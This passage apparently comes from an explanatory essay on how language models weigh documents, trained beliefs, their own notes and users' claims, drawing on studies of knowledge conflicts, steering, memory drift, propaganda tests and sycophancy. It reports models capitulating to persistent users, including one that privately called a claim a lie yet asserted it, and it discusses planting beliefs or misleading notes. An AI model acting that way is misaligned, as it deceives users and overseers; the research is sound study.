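Coherence explains some of the earlier results better than others. Xie and colleagues gave the same models both kinds of passage, which is good evidence that coherence matters. Jeripity Venkata's paper provides no further evidence, because its experiment never varies the quality of the document. It also puts Longpre's rate of ignoring documents at about 47 percent, whereas the ratios for Longpre's main model ran from 1.5 to 29.5 percent, depending largely on whether the model had trained on the question. Coherence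 can't explain that range. Even when Longpre and colleagues tried nonsensical passages, in which the United Nations might guard the gates of heaven, their model seldom returned to its original answer on unfamiliar questions. Familiarity from training therefore seems to explain much of the model's tendency to ignore documents in 2021.

The line between a document alone and open competition isn't sharp either. In ClashEval, models read one document without first committing to an answer, and their confidence still affected whether they followed it. Llama 4 Maverick behaved similarly in Jeripity Venkata's test, following a lone document for 95 percent of obscure subjects and 72 percent of famous ones. The other models almost always followed the document, so confidence could make little difference.

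It is also unclear why stating an answer first made models more resistant. Stating an answer is not evidence that it is true, so a calibrated agent would be no less willing to change its mind afterwards. But the second message in that test also announced that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more cautious. The false sentence was in the user's message, so some of the deference may have been to the user.

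Document quality, confidence and instructions probably matter in all three situations. An experiment can easily hide one of them by making another overwhelming.

### When the task decides which source should win

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, kept the conflict the same and changed what the model had to do with it. Suppose a model believes that boulders made the grooves on Phobos, one of Mars's moons. A passage might agree, might plausibly blame Mars's gravity, or might absurdly blame an alien dance party. They then set tasks that call for different sources:

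- copy out the sentence that answers the question
- answer from the passage alone
- answer from the model's own knowledge, with the passage still in view
- report both the passage's answer and the model's own, and explain the conflict

Contradiction barely affected copying, but it made every model worse at the other tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its own beliefs interfered, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones it agreed with. The passages also interfered when it had to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2 percent with passages it agreed with, 71.8 with absurd contradictions and 33.7 with plausible contradictions.

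An agent that distinguishes what is written in a passage from what is true can do all four tasks. When asked about the passage, it can answer "an alien dance party" without believing it. The score of 33.7 is harder to interpret, because the plausible passages came from real sources with factually verified answers. A model that read one and changed its answer may have learned something. It failed to follow the instruction, since the test counted only its earlier answer as correct, but its new belief wasn't necessarily worse.

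That result also conflicts with the three-regime theory, in which the instruction should determine the model's answer. GPT-5.5 adopted a false answer only 6 percent of the time under a similar instruction. It is a newer model, but it also received one bare sentence instead of a full passage, and its instructions included a warning that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues found that stronger or weaker instructions changed the scores but not the order of the three kinds of passage. A persuasive document evidently still has some influence on a model told to disregard it.

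Grading is a practical case, because companies and researchers often have one model mark another's answers against a reference answer. The grader only has to check whether the two match. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade by them. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, and it often rejected answers that meant the same thing as the reference. The problem nearly disappeared when the replacement matched what the grader already believed, so the graders had understood the task.

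Sun and colleagues worry that stronger models may make this worse, because they have more knowledge that could override a document. Lee and colleagues report more encouraging results. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of their four sets of questions. Reasoning also helped. Qwen3-30B lost 49 points on the science questions, while the version that reasons before answering lost 14.

### Which documents models prefer

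A calibrated agent's r should depend on who wrote the document. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models conflicting tables of invented data. They found that a second copy could outweigh a better source, and they also compared kinds of source. When only one of two conflicting tables had a named source, all the models tended to favour it. They generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

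This ranking suits the study's questions because the agencies were relevant to them, such as a civil registry for facts about a person. It would be risky as a general rule, since a government may be the worst source on massacres it committed. An account's follower count is weak evidence about most facts.

Most of the models even preferred an anonymous table that appeared twice to one with a named source that appeared once. Sun and colleagues found something similar with ordinary prose. Repeating a passage word for word made models answer from it about as well as, or better than, adding an explanation of why it was right, which can be evidence in a way that a second copy of the text is not.

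Models also tended not to leave a question open. If two tables disagree and neither has a source, a calibrated agent would give each a credence of about 0.5 and say that it can't tell. When Schuster and colleagues offered that answer as an option, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 percent.

Asking a model which sources are credible doesn't reliably predict which it will follow when they conflict. The researchers asked the models directly which of two types of source was more credible, for 15 pairs of types. In 38 of the 195 combinations of model and pair, the model clearly favoured one type when asked and the other when it had to settle a conflict.

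The people and places in the tables were invented, so the models had no beliefs about them from training. The study therefore shows how models choose between documents, but not whether a government document would overcome a trained belief that a social media post couldn't.

### Turning a model towards memory or context

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, described a way to change a model's preference from the inside. They worked with four small open-weight models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their method has four steps:

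1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly on its own, in several wordings, but gets wrong after reading a false passage.
2. Record the model's activations at the end of each prompt, once with the question alone and once with the passage in front of it.
3. Find the layer of the network where the average activations for the two kinds of prompt point in the most different directions, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, v.
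4. While the model processes a new question with a passage, add a multiple of v to its activations at that layer: h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards its memory, and a negative one towards the passage. On a test made from Longpre's swapped names, pushing towards memory raised the share of remembered answers from 32.8 to 80.9 percent in Google's Gemma 2, from 33.7 to 56.8 in Llama 3.1 and from 46.5 to 54.6 in Qwen3. Pushing towards the passage raised the share of answers taken from it by 6 to 19 points. At intermediate strengths, a model might mix the remembered answer with the passage's, as when Gemma wrote that the Titanic sank "in Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean".

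The direction worked on other sets of questions, though unevenly. In Llama it raised the share of remembered answers from 16 to 84 percent on one set and from 36 to 39 percent on another. Directions made with passages that agreed with the model, or were irrelevant, were similar (cosines of about 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 means identical) and had weaker but still large effects, so v doesn't capture only conflict. Part of what it captures may simply be whether there is a passage to read.

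Steering a model towards its memory or towards the passage does not make it better at choosing between them. In the main tests the remembered answer was always true and the passage always false, so steering towards memory raised accuracy and steering towards the passage lowered it. Even when there was no conflict, steering made Llama less accurate on questions it had always answered correctly. Its accuracy fell to between 81 and 98 percent when it was steered towards memory, and to between 86 and 92 percent when it was steered towards context.

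The largest gain on a more realistic task is misleading. On RGB, a test with retrieved passages, steering raised Llama's score from 62 to 82 percent. But the passages in that test were deliberately false, and the score rewarded following them. One of the "corrected" answers changed the winner of the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. On CRAG, which uses real web pages of mixed quality and true answers, the four models gained between 1 and 2.5 points. (The paper also defines positive multiples as a push towards memory, yet lists positive multiples for the cases where RGB answers moved towards the passage, so it is unclear which way the models were steered.)

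A fixed push is like raising or lowering r for every document at once. It could help a model that is generally too deferential, or one reading a collection that its operator knows to be good. To choose correctly, a model would need a different push for each question, depending on how reliable the document is and how likely its own answer is to be right. The ClashEval correction was cruder because it used only the model's final probabilities, but it varied by question, and it raised accuracy on a test where sometimes the document was right and sometimes the model was. Nobody seems to have combined this kind of per-question correction with the push. Lou and colleagues could test that by setting α from calibrated estimates of p and r.

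### Whether it matters who chose the belief

Nearly all these experiments start from the answer a model gives without a document, and don't examine how the model acquired that belief. The answers are mostly about film directors, Olympic records and capitals. Models almost certainly absorbed these beliefs from training text, since few developers have a reason to choose what their model believes about, for example, the director of an obscure film.

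The 2021 experiments come closest to testing supplied beliefs, because Longpre and colleagues chose the questions and answers they trained their model on. The model held on to those answers much more than to others. But it had already seen those exact questions in training, so the result can't separate the effects of deliberate teaching and familiarity. Slocum and colleagues planted beliefs on purpose and found that a detailed search result overturned them about as readily as it overturned an unaltered model's true beliefs. This suggests that models don't treat planted beliefs differently from others, though the evidence comes from false claims planted by one method.

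This limits what anyone can conclude about developers. When GPT-5.5 keeps its answer about a famous film, it is probably because its training text mentioned the film often. If a company trained a model on 40,000 articles repeating a claim about the company's own drug, the model might keep that claim just as firmly when a document contradicts it, even though the articles count as only one assertion. A calibrated agent would give such a claim a different p from a fact it learned from thousands of independent writers, and would let a good trial overturn it more easily. The existing studies can't show whether any model does this.

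Researchers could directly test whether a claim's source matters to a model by teaching it two sets of invented facts equally often, one through documents clearly from its developer and the other through text by many unrelated authors. Once the model was equally confident of both, they would contradict each set with documents of the same quality. If the model gave up both at the same rate, it would be responding to how often it had read a claim, not to who had made it. The researchers could then tell the model that its developer had a commercial interest in the first set and see whether those beliefs became easier to change.

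## How reliable is what an AI finds out for itself?

In most experiments on knowledge conflicts, researchers gave the model documents they had chosen. An AI at work has to find its own documents, and it also runs programs, keeps notes and reasons from what it has read. Some of these methods give much better evidence than others.

### How much trust each kind of evidence needs

The table ranks kinds of evidence by how much an AI has to take on trust when using them, from least to most.

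| What the AI has | What it has to trust |
|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof, or a calculation that anyone can rerun | The checking program, and its own reading of what the result means |
| A direct measurement | The instrument, and that nothing else affected the reading |
| Several independent reports | That most of the reporters are honest and competent, and that they didn't copy one another |
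| One web page | Its author, and that the page is what it appears to be |
| A stored note | Everything the original finding relied on, and whoever has rewritten the note since |
| An unaided chain of reasoning | Every premise and every step |

Suppose an AI wants to know which of two programs is faster. If it times both, it doesn't need anyone's opinion, but it has to assume that nothing else was slowing the computer down. If it reads on a web page that the first program is faster, it has to trust that the author timed them properly and wasn't selling the first one.

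Reasoning comes last because small error rates add up. If a model gets each step of an argument right 98 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, a 20-step argument will be free of mistakes only 67 percent of the time. The order is only a default. A note that records a careful measurement is better evidence than a carelessly written web page. A proof is a chain of reasoning, but it moves from the bottom of the table to the top once a program has checked every step.

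### A proof that contradicted the textbooks

The best case for letting an AI overrule its training comes from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n² for a list of n numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the time. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes time proportional to n³ for n points. After decades of work produced only minor speedups, computer scientists adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

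They had good reasons. Researchers had used *reductions*, which show how to turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another, to show that a much faster algorithm for any of a long list of problems would also speed up 3SUM or shortest paths. Nobody had found such an algorithm. MIT's *All Edge Sparse Triangles, Exact Triangle* (2024), lecture notes by the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams, taught students that two problems about triangles in networks were hard for this reason.

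Two years later, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses. The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers that saves about 1 percent, which the algorithm's enormous constant factors would probably wipe out. But if 1.9992 is possible, the hypothesis that nothing below 2 is possible is false. The argument has three steps:

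1. Reductions, most of them already published, turn both problems into one about triangles. Given a network with relatively few connections, decide which connections are part of a triangle.
2. This amounts to multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns, when only N²/√D entries of the result matter. Working those entries out one at a time takes about N²√D operations, and working out the whole result takes at least N².
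3. An algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 finds the whole result by repeatedly splitting the job into smaller ones. The new algorithm skips every branch that none of the wanted entries needs. Because those entries share many of their branches, about N²/D^0.063 operations are enough.

An internal Anthropic version of Claude found the algorithm while working to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. It found a way to solve the problem faster, producing 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had earlier tried similar approaches without success, then simplified and extended the result. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

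The main support for the hypotheses in the text Claude learned from was that people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. That is real evidence, but people can also fail to find an algorithm that exists. Thousands of papers assume the hypotheses are true, but they add little evidence because they all rely on the same failed searches.

Some invented numbers show how far a proof can outweigh this. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.95 in the 3SUM hypothesis and works on the problem for a long time. It has a 5 percent chance of producing a mistaken refutation, whether or not the hypothesis is true, and a further 1 percent chance of finding a sound one if the hypothesis is false. If the AI knows only that it has produced a refutation, its credence should fall from 0.95 to 0.94. If the refutation also passes a checker that accepts only one mistaken proof in 100,000, its credence should fall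 to about 0.001. The argument is the same in both cases, but in the second the AI doesn't have to trust its own reasoning.

After Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote the paper, Anthropic used an internal model to put the main results into Lean, a language in which a program checks each step of a proof. The program rejects a bad step whoever wrote it, so it doesn't matter that the model was Anthropic's own. Someone still has to check that the proof has no gaps and starts from acceptable assumptions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, for example, reports that Claude's proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and contained no unproved placeholders. A person or an AI also has to read the formal statement and check that it means the same as the theorem in English.

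Other results are even easier to check. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude Fable 5 had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials from 1939. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the disproof fitted in a single tweet. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified it by the next morning.

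If a developer had trained Claude to believe the 3SUM hypothesis, the proof should have overturned that belief just as easily. But very few of the questions people ask an AI have answers that a program can check. To judge whether a drug harms the kidneys, for example, the AI has to rely on evidence from further down the table.

### Text the model wrote itself

An AI doing research often writes a summary of what it knows and then compares it with what it finds, but it may not compare them fairly. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave models two passages of about the same length for each question, one written by the model and one from Wikipedia. They kept only the questions where one passage led the model to the right answer and the other to a wrong one.

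When only the model's own passage was right, the four models tested answered correctly 71 to 95 percent of the time. When only the Wikipedia passage was right, they did so 15 to 22 percent of the time. On one of the two sets of questions, GPT-4's own passage was the correct one in 1,120 cases and the Wikipedia passage in 763. GPT-4's scores on these two groups combine to 61.5 percent. It would have scored 59.5 percent if it had ignored Wikipedia, so it had almost no ability to tell which passage was right.

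Tan and colleagues found that models preferred generated passages to retrieved ones even when the generated passages contradicted what the models believed or were written by other models. Two things seemed to matter more than stubbornness. Generated passages resembled the question more closely, and they were complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia text into pieces that could end mid-thought. An operator can prevent these incomplete passages by giving the model whole sections.

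All four models are now old, and later work suggests that the preference is mostly for machine-written text in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, films and research papers. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges. But across 21,828 choices, models favoured their own text over other models' by only about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points.

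The same analysis did find a preference of about 15 points for a model's own text in the data from Tan and colleagues. But a model's own passage in that data usually restated what it already believed, so we can't tell whether the model liked the text or agreed with it. The question is still open, because *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that models grading texts, instead of choosing between them, scored their own family's writing higher even when nothing identified the author. Claude Sonnet was an exception and scored its own family's writing lower.

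For an AI that searches the web, a bias toward machine-written text in general may be worse than a bias toward its own writing, because so much of the web is now machine-written. The search tool can have the same bias. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a retrieval model that strongly favored human writing after training on human text, and machine writing after training on a machine-written version of the same text. An AI using a tool that favors machine writing could miss a good human source because it never appears in the results.

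### First answers, long sessions and old notes

Models tend to stick to an answer once they have given it. GPT-5.5, for example, resisted a document more after stating its own view. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that a model's first output becomes an anchor, which inclines the model to approve its work when it reviews it in the same session. The paper proposes having the model review the work in a new session, without telling it that it produced the work. This removes the anchor, but not any mistakes that come from training.

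Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, has a simpler method. He asks a chatbot to take a "second whack" at the question by looking at the evidence and sources again, and he finds that the second answer is usually better. This is more useful than asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

An AI's views can also change gradually as it reads. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the views models stated before and after a task. In one task, the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. In another, they chose their own reading on the same subjects. The researchers also gave the models practical choices that implied a political position, to see whether their actions changed too.

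| Model | Views changed after reading | Views changed after own research | Actions changed after own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

Ten rounds of debate with another model changed far more, including 54.7 percent of GPT-5's answers about moral dilemmas and safety. Encouragingly, the models' own research changed their stated views the least, perhaps because they read a wider range of sources. But their actions changed more than their stated views, so an operator who only asked GPT-5 for its opinions would have missed most of the change. These percentages count all changes, whether or not they were mistakes, and a model should sometimes change its mind when it reads a good argument. For some conservative texts, however, the effect kept growing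 as models read more of the same book, as one would expect if the sheer amount of text was persuading them.

An AI's notes carry these problems from one session to the next. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored knowledge can drift away from the truth when a system repeatedly summarises it. An AI might record that a trial of 40 patients found hints of kidney damage but half the patients dropped out. A later summary might keep only "trial found kidney damage". If each summary has a 90 percent chance of keeping the warning about the dropouts, the warning has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten summaries.

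An AI's notes can also bias the evidence it later collects, which *Belief Memory* (2026) calls *self-reinforcing error*. For example, an AI that has noted that a drug is harmful may search for the drug's name with "kidney damage", find pages about kidney damage, and become more confident that the drug is harmful. If it has noted that a website is unreliable, it may never open the site again and so never learn otherwise. *Belief Memory* proposes storing several possible conclusions with a probability for each, so that the AI can return to the alternatives. That should help, provided the AI also records where each conclusion came from.

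Even accurate notes can mislead an AI if it uses them where they don't apply. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about a user's personality, such as a dislike of spending money, and then set them professional tasks where the notes were irrelevant. The notes made the models choose worse settings for their tools in 38 to 83 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral notes.

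Better retrieval solves only part of this. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 306 questions with all the necessary records in front of it. It got 36 wrong, and in 16 of those cases two other models judged that it had lost track of how a fact stood after it changed. This was most common when the answer depended on several earlier sessions. (Human reviewers tended to blame this kind of error less often than the models did.)

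### A test with foreign propaganda

Some people try to mislead AIs by publishing false pages for them to retrieve or getting misleading text into the notes they keep. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warns that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media. A planted note may be harder to catch than a planted page, since the AI may later mistake it for one it wrote.

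NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test that the American public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed that the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for instance, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. They put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

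Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that chatbots debunked propaganda stories about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7 percent. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15 percent, even though a page passed if it had a single relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. Google's were mostly right, but Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time. Google objected that the questions were unlike normal use and that many "failed" answers still contained useful context.

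Many of these events were probably too recent for the chatbots' training data, so the result is good evidence that they can judge sources they find for themselves. They still made some strange mistakes. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, when it actually came from a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph.

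AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of chatbot answers. But the study looked at which sources the chatbots cited, and an answer can cite a source in order to reject it. NPR found that chatbots cited state media about as often as search engines did, but still debunked most of the stories.

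More worrying, the chatbots cited more Russian propaganda as the questions became more biased, according to a speaker at FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a public discussion of the think tank's research. An AI writes its own search queries, so it could bias its results in the same way without anyone trying to deceive it.

### When beliefs from training help, and when they get in the way

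Many of these errors build up while an AI works, but its weights normally stay the same, so what it learned in training can serve as a fixed point of comparison. After a long task, an operator can ask a fresh copy of the model whether it agrees with the AI's conclusion. If the copy disagrees, the AI should be able to name the evidence that changed its mind. A large new trial would be a good reason to change it. If the AI can point only to a long book it happened to read, or a note with no source, it should probably go back to its earlier view.

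Developers can also supply beliefs that make searches safer. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and colleagues found that models rejected 93 percent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of other false stories. The stories that attract fact-checkers may be easier to reject anyway. But the researchers found signs that fact-checks in a model's training data improve its later answers, so a developer might help by adding them deliberately.

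How firmly an AI should hold a belief from training depends on the evidence against it. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.99 in something its developers told it, and then finds a web page that contradicts it. If the page is as reliable as the sources in the drug example, it divides the odds that the belief is true by 19. The AI's credence should drop to 0.84, so it should keep the belief but look further. A second, independent page that is equally reliable should lower its credence to 0.22.

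Beliefs from training cause problems when an AI uses them to decide which evidence to consider. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, gave three small models one passage that agreed with their beliefs and one that didn't, and expected them to report both views. The models did this at least 10 percent better when the opposing passage was plausible than when it was far-fetched. The researchers point out that this preference for plausible passages is normally useful but risky with new scientific claims, which may also sound far-fetched. An algorithm that solves 3SUM in less than n² time would have sounded far-fetched in September 2026. If Claude had rejected everything that contradicted its training, it would have rejected the algorithm. It is better to check a surprising result more carefully and then accept what the check shows.

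An AI that checks only the claims that surprise it will miss errors that its source and its training share. Suppose it collects 100 claims, of which 80 agree with its training and 20 don't, and each group contains eight errors. Checking the 20 surprising claims will catch eight errors, whereas checking 20 at random would catch about three. But it will miss all eight errors among the claims that agree with its training. The AI should therefore check a few of those too, especially where a mistake could hurt someone.

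## How can an AI tell evidence from pressure by a user?

A user who tells an AI that it is wrong may know something the AI doesn't, or may just want a different answer. An AI is *sycophantic* if it agrees with a person because they hold or want a view, not because of evidence. An AI that never listened to users would avoid sycophancy but keep its own mistakes, as ChatGPT did when users told it about Maduro. A user's claim is testimony, and it deserves more weight the more reliable the user is.

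### How far a user's word should move an AI

Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.8 that a museum closes on Mondays, and the only other possibility is Tuesdays. A user who is right about such things 70 percent of the time says it closes on Tuesdays. The user would say this with probability 0.3 if the answer is Mondays and 0.7 if it is Tuesdays, so the AI's credence in Mondays should become:

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

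The AI should be less confident than before but keep its answer. If its confidence had started at 0.6, it would have fallen to 0.39, and the AI should have switched answers.

We can therefore test an AI for sycophancy by comparing the actual change in its credence with the change that the evidence warrants. Here the warranted fall is 0.17. An AI whose credence falls by 0.4 has given the user too much weight, and one whose credence doesn't fall at all has given the user too little.

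If the user says "Tuesdays" twice more without giving a reason, the AI's credence should stay at 0.63, because this is still one report. An AI that counted it as three would go down to 0.42 and then 0.24. Anger usually isn't evidence either, because people dislike being contradicted whether they are right or wrong. Status matters only if it makes the user more likely to be right about this question. A judge probably knows no more about museum hours than anyone else, but a user who works at the museum might be right 95 percent of the time, which would lower the AI's credence from 0.8 to 0.17.

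Even a bare "Are you sure?" can be evidence that an AI's answer is wrong. If a user questions half of the AI's wrong answers and a fifth of its right ones, the question should lower the AI's credence in an answer from 0.8 to 0.62. If the user questions every answer, the question should not change the AI's credence. Researchers testing a model usually do question every answer, but the model doesn't have that information.

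The test is harder to apply to real models because nobody knows exactly how reliable a user is. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem in *BASIL* by attributing the same opinion to either the user or a named stranger. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end. All six models in their main comparison moved further towards the opinion when it came from the user. The extra movement would take a probability of 0.5 to about 0.52 in Claude Haiku 4.5, and to 0.76 in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Unless the model had some reason to think the user was better informed than the stranger, this extra movement is sycophancy.

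Atwell and colleagues also calculated what each model's credence should have been, from the model's own estimates of how likely the evidence was. This measure is less convincing because it gives the user's opinion no weight, so it would count a sensible response to a well-informed user as an error.

### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation is that developers train models to give answers that people rate highly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) summarises a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that people give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user, and so do the models that developers train to predict those ratings. Training can therefore reward a model for agreeing with a user who is wrong.

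Shapira and colleagues think this explanation overstates the role of the user's approval. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence supporting a wrong answer. The models chose that answer somewhat more often when the sentence gave the user's opinion than when it gave a friend's. They chose it far more often when the sentence came from an apparently credible source, such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. They also followed a source more often if the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

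In another experiment, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false opinion had about the same effect in both cases. The models understood the difference, because they used it in a separate task where it affected their score. This is fairly good evidence that they weren't adjusting their answers to please whoever was watching. It doesn't refute the usual explanation, though, since training on human preferences could have given them a habit of agreeing even without an audience.

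In longer arguments, models that give in seem to be doing something closer to flattery. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a mistaken user who argued with another model for up to 25 turns. Some of the tested models displayed their reasoning, which still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the analysed turns where these models gave in. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. In its reasoning, it called this a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

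Both results may be right. The models in the audience experiment read one sentence and replied with a single letter, so they may have given that sentence too much weight as evidence. Under prolonged pressure, a model may instead assert something that it still represents as false. That is more a failure of honesty than of belief, but the model can come to believe the false statement if it saves it in its notes and reads it in a later session.

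### How often models give in

The simulated users in Tang and colleagues' experiment could never concede and had to make a new argument each turn, usually a fallacious one. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's false claim as its own view.

| Model | False factual claims, within 5 turns | False factual claims, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
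| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The figures for factual claims include the 2 to 8 percent of cases where the model didn't have the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, but a person who checked 100 turns agreed with its verdict on 88. The results are already poor after five turns, which matters because few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25.

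Some newer models resist pressure better, at least in short exchanges. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student work on engineering problems, along with the student's insistence that it was wrong. On problems the models had solved themselves, commercial models rejected the correct work 12.4 percent of the time, and three open-weight models rejected it 34.6 percent of the time. Among the commercial models, the rate was 25.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.6 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

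A test that only counts changed answers can't measure sycophancy if some of the model's first answers were wrong. *FIGS* (2026) points out that two common tests, SycEval and SYCON, give the same label to a good correction and a capitulation. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted the two separately. Lee asked four small models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

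The result depended on how much the model could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4 percent of its right ones, and its accuracy hardly changed. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2 percent and abandoned 13.6 percent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The challenge contained no information in either case, so the improvement came from having room to work through the question again.

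If a model is right at first with probability a, corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, then a challenge raises its accuracy when:

a < c / (c + k)

With the longer limit, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 66 percent and the right-hand side is 76 percent, so challenges helped. Under the same rule, better models need to be firmer, because a model that is right 95 percent of the time gains from such challenges only if c is more than 19 times k.

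### When the user, a document and the model disagree

Users often disagree with an AI that has also been given a document. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on common-sense questions and school mathematics. They first asked each question alone to find out what the model believed. Then they added an assertion from a user, a document, or both in either order, with each assertion supporting the right answer or a wrong one. Counting the question alone, this made 13 versions of each question.

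The researchers estimated how much each source affected the chance of a right answer. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, although both made the same kinds of assertion under different labels. Post-training strengthened this preference. On average, the Llama models gave users more weight than documents before post-training and less afterward. A mild preference for documents is reasonable, since someone has often checked a document before publishing it. But the preference nearly disappeared when the researchers rewrote the assertions to suit the context of each question, so a user who writes fluently might get as much weight as a document.

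The models were bad at telling true assertions from false ones. When a model's own answer was wrong and the source was right, it adopted the right answer 78 to 90 percent of the time on average, depending on the source and the questions. When its own answer was right and the source was wrong, it kept its answer only 31 to 41 percent of the time. A bare assertion includes no evidence to check, so a model could judge it only by its confidence in its own answer. Most of the models evidently made little use of that confidence.

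### How the wording of a belief changes the response

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested them on open models with up to about 30 billion parameters. They tested each model only on facts it already knew. For example, a model counted as persuaded that London is the capital of France only if it said yes when asked about London and no when asked about Paris.

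Some of the differences were sensible. Models were less likely to accept a claim that "might" be true, or one that the user's brother believed, and more likely to accept one that cited an authority. Other differences had nothing to do with evidence. Models were unusually likely to accept claims that were written in a formal tone, made as an emotional appeal, phrased as a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France") or worded as if an adult were talking to a small child. An AI that follows commands about what to do may also accept claims because they are phrased as commands.

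Claims that began with "Suppose" were also persuasive, but a model that answers "London" after a user says "Suppose London is the capital of France" may just be accepting the premise for the sake of argument. The study used no true claims, so it can't show whether a wording that makes models resist falsehoods also makes them resist corrections. Larger models were generally harder to persuade in the Llama and Gemma families, but not in the Qwen family.

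Simply stating a wrong answer can mislead a model more often than citing an authority for it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that can process images as well as text. In a single turn, a plain statement of the wrong answer misled the models 58 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for claims of authority and 40 percent for social pressure. When the pressure lasted several turns, social pressure had more effect than claims of authority. Tang and colleagues also found that emotional appeals weakened a model's position the most. A user's feelings can be a reason to reply more kindly, but they aren't evidence that the user's claim is true.

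### Too much weight for criticism

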